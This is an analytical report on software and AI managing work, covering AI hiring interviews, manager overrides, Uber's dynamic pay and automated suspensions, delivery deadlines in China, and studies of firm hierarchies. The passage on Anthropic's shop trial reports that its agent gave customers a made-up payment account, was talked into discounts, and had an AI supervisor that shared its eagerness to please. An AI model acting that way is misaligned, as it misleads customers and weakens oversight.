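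eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed roughly twice as long to review the AI interviews, about 7% of which had technical faults. The extra review time resembles the checking time in Xu and colleagues' model. Here it may be worth it, since the firm ended up with more people in the job.

A second set of experiments covers more skilled work. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, advertised four engineering jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview, which 1,108 completed. Some recruiters then saw an AI report on each candidate alongside the CV, while others saw only the CV and an automatic score of how well it matched the job. A hiring manager interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. Of those shortlisted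 with the AI report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others.

In the second experiment, 34,493 people applied for one junior job, and the researchers randomly chose which of them had to do the AI interview. The pass rate among finalists was 20 percentage points higher with the AI interview, but the standard error is 11.8 points, so the true difference could plausibly be zero. The first experiment's estimate is better, at about twice its standard error, but still imprecise. Two of the researchers work for micro1, the company that built the AI interviewer.

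The mechanism is easier to believe than the exact size of the effect. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill on their CV that they could not demonstrate at all. An independent expert who checked 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's ratings of whether a candidate had a skill. In older data from the same platform, Aka and colleagues found that the AI report improved predictions of who would pass the final interview far more for junior candidates than for experienced ones, whose CVs already contain a good deal of information.

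Much of the burden falls on applicants. Three-quarters of those invited never finished the interview. In the first experiment, the 1,108 who did spent 550 to 740 hours in total on interviews for four job openings. Avery and colleagues (2026, cited by Aka and colleagues) ran a US experiment with about 3,000 applicants for technology jobs and found that requiring a recorded interview for an AI to evaluate cut the number who continued by about 53%. The most qualified applicants and women were the most likely to drop out, a loss that a firm would miss if it looked only at the quality of its finalists.

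In both sets of experiments, the AI collects information and people use it to make hiring decisions. The results support using software to collect that information, at least for junior jobs, but the experiments don't test letting it make the decisions too.

### When managers overrule the software

The older evidence comes from firms where managers could ignore the software's recommendations. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test scored each applicant, but managers could still hire a low scorer over a high scorer.

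A manager might overrule a hiring test because she noticed something in person that it missed, in which case her exceptions should turn out well. Or she may simply prefer an applicant, or misjudge them. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions made worse hires on average. According to Aka and colleagues' summary of the result, the people these managers hired left sooner than the algorithm's choices would have. Length of stay is a narrow measure, because a worker can stay for years and do the job badly, but early departures are expensive in work with high turnover.

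Overriding software helps in some cases. In a 2020 field experiment at a car parts retailer, Kesavan and Kushwaha compared profits when merchants could override the software's recommendations on which products to stock with profits when they could not. Overrides reduced profitability by about 6% overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing, where the software had little history to learn from, but lowered it for established products.

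A firm could therefore give managers the final say on new products, new sites or unusual weeks, and restrict it elsewhere. It would first have to find out where managers do better than the software. Amazon staff thought they had to enforce their staffing algorithm's plans to measure its accuracy, but the company could enforce the plans on some randomly chosen shifts, let managers change them on others, and compare the two groups.

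Accuracy is also not the only reason to keep a person involved, since people evidently value human review even when it doesn't catch every mistake. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, describes two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants whom an AI had rejected thought better of the organisation if a human manager then reviewed the decision. It also cites experiments by Takano in which human checkpoints removed some unsupported claims from AI-written CV content but missed subtle errors.

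### What a good boss is worth

The comparison so far is between software and managers on a single task, such as choosing whom to hire. Supervisors do much more, and economists have measured what the whole job contributes.

*The Value of Bosses*, published in 2015 by Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, used records from a large company whose computers logged the output of its service workers. Because workers changed supervisors, the study could compare the same person's output under different bosses. It estimated that replacing a boss from the bottom tenth with one from the top tenth raised a team's output by at least as much as adding one person to a team of nine, or about 11%. Workers with better bosses were also less likely to leave the firm.

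Given that result, whether software beats a manager depends on which manager it is compared with. A firm that gave every team the same competent software might gain wherever supervision is poor and lose wherever it is very good, and it has more to lose if its best supervisors are its main advantage. The AI interviewer seems to have helped partly by being consistent, and a scheduling program might help a weak supervisor in the same way.

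The software may also leave out the work that makes a manager valuable. In *Making the Invisible Hand Visible*, Virginia Minni studied ten years of records on 200,000 white-collar workers and 30,000 managers at a multinational. She identified good managers by how quickly the firm had promoted them, and used its regular rotation of managers between teams to measure the effect of getting one. Workers who got a good manager moved more often to other jobs within the firm, sideways as well as upwards. Their productivity and careers improved, and the gains lasted after the manager left.

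Minni's explanation is that good managers discover what people are good at and move them to work that suits them. None of the 15 tasks in the OECD survey involves this. Software that allocates tonight's tasks needs data on who is on shift and how fast they work, but moving a claims clerk into fraud investigation depends on noticing an aptitude that isn't recorded in her current job, and the benefit may take years to appear. An AI with access to everyone's work might eventually detect such aptitudes more often than a busy manager does. A firm that removes the manager before then would save the salary at once but would notice badly matched jobs slowly, if at all.

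### AI agents in charge of other agents

In the examples so far, software manages people. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, can also manage each other. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent splits a question into parts, gives each part to another agent and combines their answers. On the company's own test of research tasks, this system did about 90% better than a single agent. But it used about 15 times as much computation as an ordinary chat, so it is worth using only for questions whose answers are valuable enough.

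Any new supervisor might recognise these problems. Early versions of the lead agent started 50 assistants for a simple question. When its instructions were short and vague, two assistants would do the same search and leave another part of the question untouched. Anthropic responded by making the lead agent specify an objective, a format for the answer, the tools to use and the limits of each task. This is assigning work, the supervisor's first function, and it shows that dividing up work still costs money when no people are involved. The money goes to computation instead of salaries, and a firm can buy more computation much faster than it can train managers.

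Research is a more forgiving test than running a business, because a wasted search harms nobody, while a business involves money, suppliers and customers. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius and running on Anthropic's Claude model, chose the stock, set prices, messaged customers and asked Andon Labs staff to do the physical work.

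Claudius found suppliers and adapted to requests, but lost money over about a month. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for about $15. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost because it quoted prices without research, and it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Customers repeatedly talked it into giving them discount codes. They worked for an AI company and many enjoyed testing the agent, so an ordinary shop might have been easier to run.

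The shop did much better in the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025. Newer models ran it, with better tools for tracking stock, costs and customers. Weeks in which it sold goods at a loss mostly disappeared, and the business expanded to other cities.

Anthropic also made another agent Claudius's boss, as chief executive. The chief executive set targets and cut the number of discounts by about 80%. But it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it allowed more refunds and store credits, which also cost the shop money. Anthropic judged that the shop may have become profitable despite the chief executive.

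The supervisor may have been a weak check because both agents ran on Claude models. If both are inclined to please whoever is asking, a request that persuades the subordinate is likely to persuade the supervisor too. A human supervisor is more likely to object because she usually differs from her staff in experience and interests.

The trial involved a single small business and models that are now at least a year old, so its failures are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Its more lasting lesson is how the results improved. Anthropic credited both newer models and procedures, such as requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before promising anything to a customer. Those procedures came from people who had watched the first version fail.

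## What happens when software does the managing, as on ride-hailing and delivery platforms?

The agent that ran Anthropic's office shop managed one small business, but platform firms have used software to manage far larger operations for more than a decade. A platform firm is a company whose software matches customers with workers, usually classed as independent contractors, and sets the terms. Researchers have studied Uber, which offers rides, food delivery and freight, more closely than any other platform firm. According to Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2026* (2026), its algorithms support more than 1.5 million trips an hour. If human dispatchers took two minutes to assign each trip, Uber would need more than 50,000 of them on duty at any moment.

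An Uber driver crosses town because of a price, as a trader in a market would, whereas Coase's workman changes department because someone orders him to. But Uber sets both the price the passenger pays and the price the driver receives.

### One trip, step by step

Suppose a passenger in London asks for a car on a wet Friday evening.

| Step | Manager's function | What the driver can see | Where a person can intervene |
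|---|---|---|---|
| Driver logs on | Staffing | His own past earnings | He chooses when to start and stop |
| Software picks a driver | Assigning work | The offer, but not why he got it | He can decline |
| Software sets the fare | Pricing | Nothing | The passenger can decline |
| Software sets the driver's pay | Setting pay | The amount, before he accepts | He can decline but not negotiate |
| App records the trip | Monitoring | Part of the record | He can request his data afterwards |
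| Passenger rates the driver | Evaluating | His average score | The passenger chooses the score |
| Suspension or removal | Discipline and dismissal | Sometimes nothing until it happens | Uber's staff, if they review the case |

Location and estimated arrival time used to determine most matches between drivers and jobs. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports an allegation by Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, that Uber has since moved to much more complex allocation. A driver can turn down an offer, but he doesn't know whether that affects the next one, whereas a warehouse worker who suspects his supervisor of passing him over for refusing work can ask her. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), one driver says that after two refusals he starts to wonder whether the system is ignoring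 him, and accepts the next job whether it suits him or not.

The biggest change came in pricing. Uber used to charge British passengers by distance and time and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. At 25%, the driver received £15 of a £20 fare and £22.50 of a £30 fare. In early 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London, which sets the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber can now charge £30 and still pay the driver £15. Drivers no longer see the fare, and Uber bars them from asking passengers about it. Before the ban, one driver learned that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32.

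During the trip the app records when the driver is waiting, on the way to the pickup or carrying a passenger. When drivers used data protection law to request their records, Uber typically sent each driver 40 to 45 files, about 35 of which were tables from different parts of its systems. The files had no identifier linking each payment to its trip, so Binns and colleagues had to match payments to trips by timestamp.

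Suspending a worker is the decision that a conventional firm would most expect a manager to make. After complaints from more than 170 French drivers, the Dutch data protection authority examined Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022. Uber had automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose ratings were low, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French regulator that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber about €825 million. According to a report carried by Euronext, Uber will appeal, and a spokesperson said its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions.

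Dismissal looks like the clearest case of Farach's floor, the decisions that still need a person. If the regulator is right, Uber left dismissals to software for years, so the need for a person here comes from law rather than from limits in the technology. The EU's Platform Work Directive also requires a human to make such decisions.

People still do some of the managing. Uber's regional teams launch services in new cities and deal with drivers and regulators. Uber seems to handle disputes less well. When one driver challenged the size of Uber's share, the company told him that he had seen the price and accepted it, then cut off the exchange.

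### 34,000 employees and 9.7 million drivers and couriers

Uber reported about 34,000 employees in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). In its remarks on the last quarter of that year, it reported 9.7 million monthly drivers and couriers, or about 285 for every employee.

Most of the 34,000 do not supervise drivers. They include engineers, lawyers and people who work in freight. The ratio of 285 is therefore not a span of control, although it is nearly six times the widest span in the first section's table. If a tenth of the 34,000 dealt with drivers, the ratio for that group would be 2,850.

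The 9.7 million are not full-time staff either. They took home a little over $24 billion in the quarter, or roughly $190 a week each. Many of them must either work few hours or live in countries where earnings are low.

A span also implies that a manager has particular people to direct, appraise and answer for. Uber's drivers and couriers can log off, work for a rival the same evening or never come back, without any manager losing a member of her team. The ratio is therefore evidence of how much work Uber can organise without a supervisor for each person, but weak evidence of how many people a supervisor could handle. It also depends on drivers' legal status. The first business risk in Uber's own summary is that drivers might be classed as employees, workers or quasi-employees instead of contractors.

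### What happened to drivers' pay in Britain

Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, obtained the records of 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, which collected the data on the drivers' behalf. The study compares the year before dynamic pricing with the year after.

The result depends on what counts as work. A British employment tribunal counted all the time a driver is logged in and available, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2021. Uber pays only for the time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger.

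| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, before the driver's costs | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time on the way to a pickup or on a trip | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives the share of available time that Uber pays for, which fell from about 60% to 53%. If that share had stayed at 60%, hourly pay would have fallen only to about £21.50, so roughly four-fifths of the drop came from longer waiting and one-fifth from lower pay while driving.

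Dynamic pricing may not be the only reason drivers wait longer for passengers. Drivers in the study said that Uber had recruited many newcomers, perhaps 10,000. More drivers sharing the same passengers would lengthen the wait under any pricing system. Uber has little reason to prevent longer waits, because a waiting driver costs it almost nothing and makes the next pickup faster. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers.

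The average also hides large differences between drivers. Among the 114 drivers with records for every month of both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Average hourly earnings for the whole group fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper calls this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, which can be true only if these two figures, unlike the others, are not adjusted for inflation.

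Changes in Uber's share of the fare are easier to tie to the new pricing, since a fixed percentage cannot vary from trip to trip. The median share rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. The mean stayed at 25% because on other trips Uber paid the driver more than the passenger paid. Uber can therefore truthfully say that its average share has been stable, even though drivers get a smaller part of the fare than before on most trips.

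Even the stable average share per trip understates Uber's share of what passengers pay, because Uber keeps a larger share of expensive fares. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. Its average share per trip is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%. This helps explain why the amount Uber keeps after paying the driver rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour on a trip. That comparison starts in January 2020, so the pandemic affects the earlier figure, and it ignores Uber's other costs.

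Uber rejected the study and said it did not recognise the figures, according to a statement printed in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). The company said that British drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, more than in the same months of 2024, and that they receive a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber were paid. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls, if more people drive or drivers work longer, so the £1 billion does not contradict the study's main finding. Uber also said that every driver sees what a trip will pay before accepting it, according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*.

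A fairer objection is that the sample may not be representative. The 258 drivers are a tiny part of about 100,000 in Britain, and all 258 had signed up with an organisation that campaigns against Uber's pay system. People with grievances are more likely to do that. The sample is also somewhat younger than the trade as a whole. These are good reasons to doubt that 82% of all British drivers lost out, but weaker reasons to doubt the change in Uber's share, because the same pricing system covers all drivers.

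Worker Info Exchange's international arm has since taken the matter to court in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. As evidence for its side, it commissioned the consultancy Oxera, which estimated that dynamic pay had cost affected British drivers £5,300 a year on average since 2021, and Dutch drivers €7,500 a year since 2022.

American estimates of Uber's share vary even more. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School studied three veteran drivers with 50,000 trips between them. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) reports his finding that drivers once kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar and now keep less than half in many cities. Tests by Consumer Reports found that Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and 49.5%. Uber's figure is 21% for the third quarter of 2025, according to The Rideshare Guy, a publication for drivers.

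Accounting explains part of the gap, because Uber deducts insurance and third-party fees before it calculates its share. Sherman examined these costs on 100 nearly identical trips by one driver on one 60-mile route. The costs Uber reported ranged from $13.75 to $50. They did not vary with the time of day or the type of service, as accident risk might, but were higher when the fare was higher and the driver's pay was lower. Costs that follow the difference between fare and pay this closely look as if they were allocated afterwards, and deducting them would keep Uber's reported share steady whatever the driver received. However, one driver on one route is weak evidence about all of Uber's accounts.

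### Paying people differently for the same job

With separate prices, platforms can also pay each driver a different amount. The law professor Veena Dubal argues that they already do. She uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for apps personalising pay with data they gather about each driver (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2023).

Personalised pay could save a platform money. Suppose Uber needs three drivers for three similar trips, and they would accept £8, £10 and £12. With one rate for everyone, it has to offer £12 and spends £36. If it could guess each driver's minimum, it would spend £30. An app can learn about those minimums from the offers that drivers refuse. Kala (2025) bases a test on these refusals. If Uber personalises pay, the new system's effect on earnings should differ between drivers who often reject offers and drivers who rarely do.

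Direct comparisons of what drivers are offered have found small differences in pay. In 2023 two brothers opened their apps in the same room and found nearly identical jobs, with slightly better pay for one of them. More Perfect Union, a campaigning news outlet, ran a larger trial, described in *What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same Room*. Over about 45 minutes the drivers were offered the same ride 46 times, and 29 of those times at least one driver was offered less than the others. Where only two drivers' offers differed, the gap was seven cents. The trial was too small and short to show why the offers differed, and a gap of a few cents might come from small differences in position or timing.

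Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was working towards offering "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", and mentioned drivers' preferences and behaviour. Some of that could be harmless, such as sending long trips to people who like them. Uber denies personalising prices for passengers, and its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) attributes the differences between fares to changing market conditions.

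Binns and colleagues also used the Oxford data to train a statistical model that predicts the pay for a trip from more than 60 features, such as distance, duration and time of day. A model trained on 2021 explained 84% of the variation in 2022, but one trained on 2022 did far worse for 2023 than simply guessing the average. Years of knowledge about which jobs pay well had suddenly lost much of their value. A model trained on 2023 then explained 89% of the variation in 2024, so pay under the new system follows mostly from the trip. That leaves limited room for large personal differences but plenty for small ones, and 5% less on every job would matter a great deal to the person receiving it.

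The other clue is that drivers whose hourly pay held up or rose had somewhat higher acceptance rates than drivers whose pay fell. If Uber simply paid more to people who turn down jobs, selective drivers should have done better. But hourly pay counts time spent waiting, and drivers who turn down more jobs wait longer, so this doesn't rule out personalised offers.

Drivers sometimes receive different offers for the same ride, but nobody outside Uber has shown that the company bases the differences on estimates of the lowest pay each driver will accept. Uber could settle the question with its own records, and the court in Amsterdam may require it to disclose some of them.

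### Delivery riders in China

Food delivery platforms also use deadlines to put pressure on workers. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of the delivery companies Meituan and Ele.me. The longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders described running red lights and riding against traffic to arrive on time.

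A system that sets deadlines from past delivery times can tighten them without anyone deciding to. Riders speed up to avoid penalties for lateness, recorded delivery times fall, and the system sets shorter deadlines. A dispatcher who had ridden the route would know if a 25-minute deadline required breaking traffic laws, but arrival times do not show this. One rider cannot stop the process by slowing down, because that rider would be penalized while the others kept the average fast.

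Ele.me responded within a day by promising a button that let customers give a rider five or ten extra minutes. This left the decision to customers and did not change how deadlines were set. The government went further in July 2021, when seven agencies told the platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" for assessing riders, to use moderate values for order numbers and punctuality, and to relax delivery deadlines. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 also require companies that dispatch work to improve how their software handles orders, pay, working time and penalties.

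The Chinese rules address the objective a company gives its software, while the Dutch fine concerned individual decisions that no person had reviewed. Human review would not have helped a rider with an impossible deadline, because the record would correctly show that he was late. But a rule about objectives is hard to enforce from outside, because the companies hold the data that would show whether deadlines have become more generous.

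### What drivers and passengers gain

The best-known study of why many people choose this work is *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), by Chen, Chevalier, Rossi and Oehlsen. It uses hourly records of Uber drivers in the United States to estimate the lowest pay at which each driver would work in a given hour. A driver's gain is the difference between this and what he earns. Someone who would drive on a Tuesday morning for $12 and earns $20 gains $8. On Tuesday evening, when his children are at home, he might want $35, so he stays off the road. A fixed shift covering both times would not let him do that.

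They estimated that drivers gained more than twice as much as they would under less flexible arrangements, and that drivers would cut their hours by more than two-thirds if they had to work fixed hours at the same pay. Two of the four researchers had worked for Uber, and the data come from the mid-2010s, when pay still depended on time and distance. The basic result is still credible, because drivers' hours varied a great deal from week to week and a supervisor with a rota could not have accommodated that variation.

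Dynamic pay makes the finding less reassuring. Chen and colleagues measured drivers' gain as the gap between their pay and the least they would accept. A company that learned to personalise offers could capture that gap, so drivers could lose much of the value of flexible hours even while remaining free to choose when they work.

Passengers benefit from shorter waits and new drivers from easy entry. Uber describes its platform as a way to earn money without applying for a job or working a fixed schedule, which may be valuable to someone who has just lost a job or moved to a new country. Both benefits come partly at the expense of existing drivers, because more people share the same trips when it is easier to join. One driver told the Oxford researchers that passengers credit AI for how quickly a car arrives, when the reason is that more drivers are sitting around.

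Platforms could avoid some of this harm without losing these benefits. In February 2024 Lyft guaranteed drivers a minimum share of what passengers pay, without giving up flexible hours or automatic matching. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026) studied the change in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* and present such guarantees as a possible alternative to minimum pay laws.

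### Firms with employees

Of these findings, unpaid waiting depends most on the terms of the work. A supermarket pays cashiers even when there are no customers, so it has a reason to buy software that schedules fewer idle hours. Uber does not pay drivers while they wait for a request, so it saves nothing by reducing their idle time. Legal status does not remove this difference by itself. British drivers have been workers with a right to the minimum wage since the 2021 ruling, but Uber still pays them only from the moment they set off for a pickup.

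Uber's ratio of 285 would also fall under ordinary employment. An employer has to recruit people, arrange their hours, train them and deal with their absences, and even good software leaves some of that to managers. A conventional firm could not expect to reach Uber's ratio just by buying similar software, because Uber leaves work to its drivers that the firm would have to do itself.

Pay set separately for each worker could spread beyond ride-hailing and delivery platforms. Employers learn less than platforms do about the lowest pay a worker would accept, because employees have an agreed wage and usually can't refuse a task. But many employers pay bonuses and premiums for extra shifts, and an app that records who takes a Sunday shift for £10 extra and who waits for £20 collects the same kind of information. According to *Gig Companies Are Using Your Data* (Sheera, 2026), which cites a report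 by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, American software vendors are already selling the ride-hailing model of pay to other sectors.

The unequal access to information does not depend on contractor status. A warehouse picker whose target comes from software, like a driver who can't see the fare or a rider who can't see how the company set his deadline, knows the result but not the rule behind it. The drivers in the Oxford study could check what had happened to their pay only because data protection law entitled them to their records and an organisation had the staff to collect and interpret them. European employees have the same right to their data, but most have never needed to learn what their employer's software records.

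## Are firms getting flatter, and is AI the reason?

Unlike platform firms, which never had a supervisor for every ten drivers, conventional companies have a hierarchy that software could shrink. If software takes over part of their managers' work, these companies should end up with fewer layers, wider spans of control or lower managerial intensity, and researchers have looked for all three. Large American firms were becoming flatter at the top long before they used AI. Since 2010, firms that adopted AI or work-management software have usually become slightly flatter afterwards, but one of the largest studies found the opposite.

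### Flattening before AI

Rajan and Wulf (2003), in *The Flattening Firm*, studied job descriptions, reporting lines and pay between 1986 and 1999 at more than 300 large US firms, which had almost 50,000 employees on average. The average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from four to seven, according to NBER's *The Flattening of Corporate Management*. Over the same years, the number of levels between the chief executive and the division heads fell.

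These records cover only the top of each firm, so they don't show whether first-line supervisors, who make up most managers, had larger teams. Three more people reporting to the chief executive make no visible difference to managerial intensity in a firm of 50,000 employees.

Competition explains some of this early flattening. Guadalupe and Wulf (2010) studied firms before and after the 1989 free trade agreement between the United States and Canada, and concluded that tougher competition made firms flatter. According to strategy+business, they measured how many managers reported to the chief executive and how many layers separated the chief executive from a division manager. Ewens and Giroud find the same pattern in recent data, with flatter hierarchies at firms whose products face a greater threat from rivals. This complicates any study of AI, because a firm under competitive pressure may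 buy AI and cut managers at the same time without the AI causing the cuts.

### Layers inferred from CVs

Ewens and Giroud have the broadest data on whole hierarchies, inferring layers from the job moves in online CVs. They find that the average number of layers at US public firms fell between 2016 and 2023. Yet only 18% of firms changed their number of layers, and three-quarters of the changes were increases.

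Both findings can be true because the set of listed firms changes. Suppose ten listed firms have ten layers each. If two leave the stock market and two younger firms with four layers each join, the average falls from 10 to 8.8, although no firm has removed a layer. The fall in the average is therefore weak evidence that existing firms are cutting their hierarchies.

To test the effect of AI, Ewens and Giroud compared each firm with itself over time, using the share of its job advertisements that asked for AI skills. When that share rose by one percentage point, the number of layers fell by about 0.6%. At that rate, the share would have to rise by about 17 points for a firm with ten layers to lose one.

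The estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1.3% to a rise of 0.1%, so the data are compatible with no effect. Three other measures of AI skills gave similar results, but all four come from the same kind of job advertisement, so their agreement adds little evidence. Ewens and Giroud acknowledge that the test is weak because so few firms changed their number of layers.

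They also compared firms that have many layers with firms of similar size in the same industry that have few. These are the differences their estimates imply for a firm with twice as many layers:

| | Average firm | Firm with twice as many layers |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit, as a share of assets | −2% | 1.6 points higher |
| Overheads, as a share of assets | 31% | 5.6 points higher |
| Revenue per employee | $586,000 | $119,000 lower |
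| Volatility of the share price | 55% | 2.9 points lower |

Firms with more layers spend more on overheads but still earn more, and they are less volatile. Ewens and Giroud connect the lower volatility to the knowledge hierarchy, in which managers solve problems that would otherwise disrupt the business. If they are right, a firm that removes a layer would save money immediately but have less stable results later. But these are correlations, and a profitable, stable firm may just be able to afford more managers. A newer abstract of the paper also reports that flatter firms coped better with the Covid-19 shock.

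The reported average also changed from ten layers to six in the paper's newer abstract, which describes a sample with more firms and 18.1 million employees. CVs cover about half the workforce of the typical firm, and Ewens and Giroud left out parts of retail, airlines and shipping because too few workers there have useful online profiles. Those industries employ many shift workers, and scheduling software might matter most there.

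### Fewer managers per employee

Two other studies measure the mix of staff instead of the number of layers. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022) used CVs to count AI specialists at US public firms outside the technology sector between 2010 and 2018. A large (one standard deviation) increase in the share of AI specialists went with a rise of 1.6 percentage points in the share of junior staff. The share of team leads and middle managers fell by 0.8 points and the share of senior managers by 0.7.

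The shares can shift this way without a firm losing any managers. For example, a firm with 690 junior staff, 200 middle managers and 110 senior managers is close to the average mix in the data. If it hires 55 more juniors and changes nothing else, its junior share rises from 69% to 70.6%. Firms that invested in AI did grow faster, so this kind of growth probably explains part of the result. Babina and colleagues also found that a firm's hierarchy in 2010 did not predict how much it later invested in AI. That makes it less likely that firms with unusual hierarchies were simply the ones that chose AI, but something else could still have changed in the same firms during those eight years.

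Gulati and colleagues studied a different technology, shared project boards and similar tools. They counted a firm as an adopter once it advertised a job that required Jira, Smartsheet or Clarizen, then compared 622 adopters with 941 similar firms for up to four years before and after adoption. Managerial intensity fell by 0.8 percentage points at the adopters, relative to the other firms. The average was 25%, so this is a 3.2% fall, or about 80 fewer managers than a firm of 10,000 people would otherwise have had.

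Firms that adopted the tools kept adding managers, but more slowly than they added other staff. The same was true across the whole sample of 3,017 firms, where the number of managers grew by 2.8% a year between 2010 and 2019 and the number of other employees by 4.6%. Managerial intensity fell by about 0.3 points a year, or 2.8 points over the period, while the share of firms using the tools rose from 4% to 41%. If adoption lowered each new adopter's managerial intensity by 0.8 points, the tools would account for about a tenth of the overall decline.

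Gulati and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. Adopting Tableau, which makes charts but does not help people work together, had no such effect. When they used adoption by a firm's peers to predict its own adoption, the estimated fall was 6.2 points, more than seven times the main estimate. This large gap calls for caution, since firms may share market conditions with their peers as well as software. Gulati and colleagues say they cannot be confident that their estimates are causal, because firms choose when to adopt.

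The size of the fall also depends on their definition of a manager, which covers the top two of four seniority levels and leaves out first-line supervisors. When they added the next level down, the fall doubled to 1.7 points.

### A study that found more managers

In *Artificial intelligence adoption and the demand for managerial expertise*, Liudmila Alekseeva, Mireia Giné, Sampsa Samila and José Azar reach the opposite conclusion, using about 375 million US job advertisements published between 2010 and 2022. They report that firms with more AI adoption advertised more managerial jobs, and that these jobs made up a larger share of their vacancies. IESE, the business school where three of them work, puts the increase at 2.5% to 7.5% for each percentage point of AI adoption. The effect was strongest in manufacturing and in firms that spend heavily on research.

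Managers' share of a firm's vacancies can rise while their share of its staff falls. Suppose a firm has 750 workers and 250 managers, and replaces the tenth of each group that leaves in a year. It advertises 75 ordinary jobs and 25 managerial ones, so a quarter of its vacancies are for managers. The next year it again advertises 75 ordinary jobs, but it also reorganises, and replaces only 30 of the 40 managers who leave. Managers now account for 30 of its 105 vacancies, or 29%, while their share of staff has fallen from 25% to 24%. Job advertisements also miss internal promotions, through which many people become managers.

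This can't be the whole explanation, because Gulati and colleagues found that adopters of work-management software also hired fewer managers for each non-manager. The kind of technology probably matters too. A project board helps colleagues coordinate without a manager, whereas the AI that firms hired for in the 2010s was mostly machine learning, which specialists built into products and forecasts. A manufacturer that develops a new product with machine learning needs someone to launch it, sell it and deal with partners.

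The skills listed in the job advertisements fit this account. Firms that adopted more AI asked managerial candidates more often for creativity, sales management and dealing with stakeholders, and less often for budgeting, planning and managing staff. Many of the extra "managers" may therefore manage a product or a group of customers and have few or no subordinates.

Different periods explain little, because the study of vacancies runs from 2010 to 2022 and overlaps with each of the other three. The studies differ much more in what they count:

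| Study | Years | Technology | Measure of hierarchy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewens and Giroud | 2016–2023 | Advertisements asking for AI skills | Layers | −0.6% per percentage point |
| Babina and colleagues | 2010–2018 | AI specialists on the staff | Share of middle and senior managers | −1.5 points per standard deviation |
| Gulati and colleagues | 2010–2019 | Work-management software | Managerial intensity | −0.8 points after adoption |
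| Alekseeva and colleagues | 2010–2022 | Advertisements asking for AI skills | Managerial vacancies | +2.5% to +7.5% per percentage point |

The three studies that measure people in post all find flatter firms. They are better evidence on whether firms are getting flatter than the study of vacancies, which is better evidence on what firms wanted new managers to do.

### What generative AI has changed so far

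Nearly all of this evidence predates generative AI, and none of it covers AI agents capable of long tasks. What happened at firms that hired machine learning specialists in 2015 is a poor guide to what will happen at firms that give every clerk a chatbot or put agents in charge of projects.

*Skill Deprioritization* (2026) compares job advertisements at 1,820 listed US companies in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to how exposed each company's occupations were to generative AI. At more exposed companies, demand for coordination skills fell by 21.3% and demand for skills in dividing up work fell by 23%, relative to less exposed ones. Demand for monitoring skills also fell. Demand for skills in allocating staff to tasks, designing incentives and resolving conflicts did not change significantly.

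The last result fits the argument that settling disputes takes authority as well as information. The result on allocating staff is more surprising, since software already does this on platforms and in warehouses. But an office manager deciding which analyst should handle a difficult client may rely on knowledge that no system records. All these results measure changes in what companies asked of new recruits, at companies that could have used AI, whether or not they did. The paper treats them as early signals of what firms expected.

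Later studies find the clearest job losses in entry-level positions. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tracked 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into the business. Junior employment fell sharply after adoption, whereas Babina and colleagues had found that the share of junior workers rose at firms that hired AI specialists.

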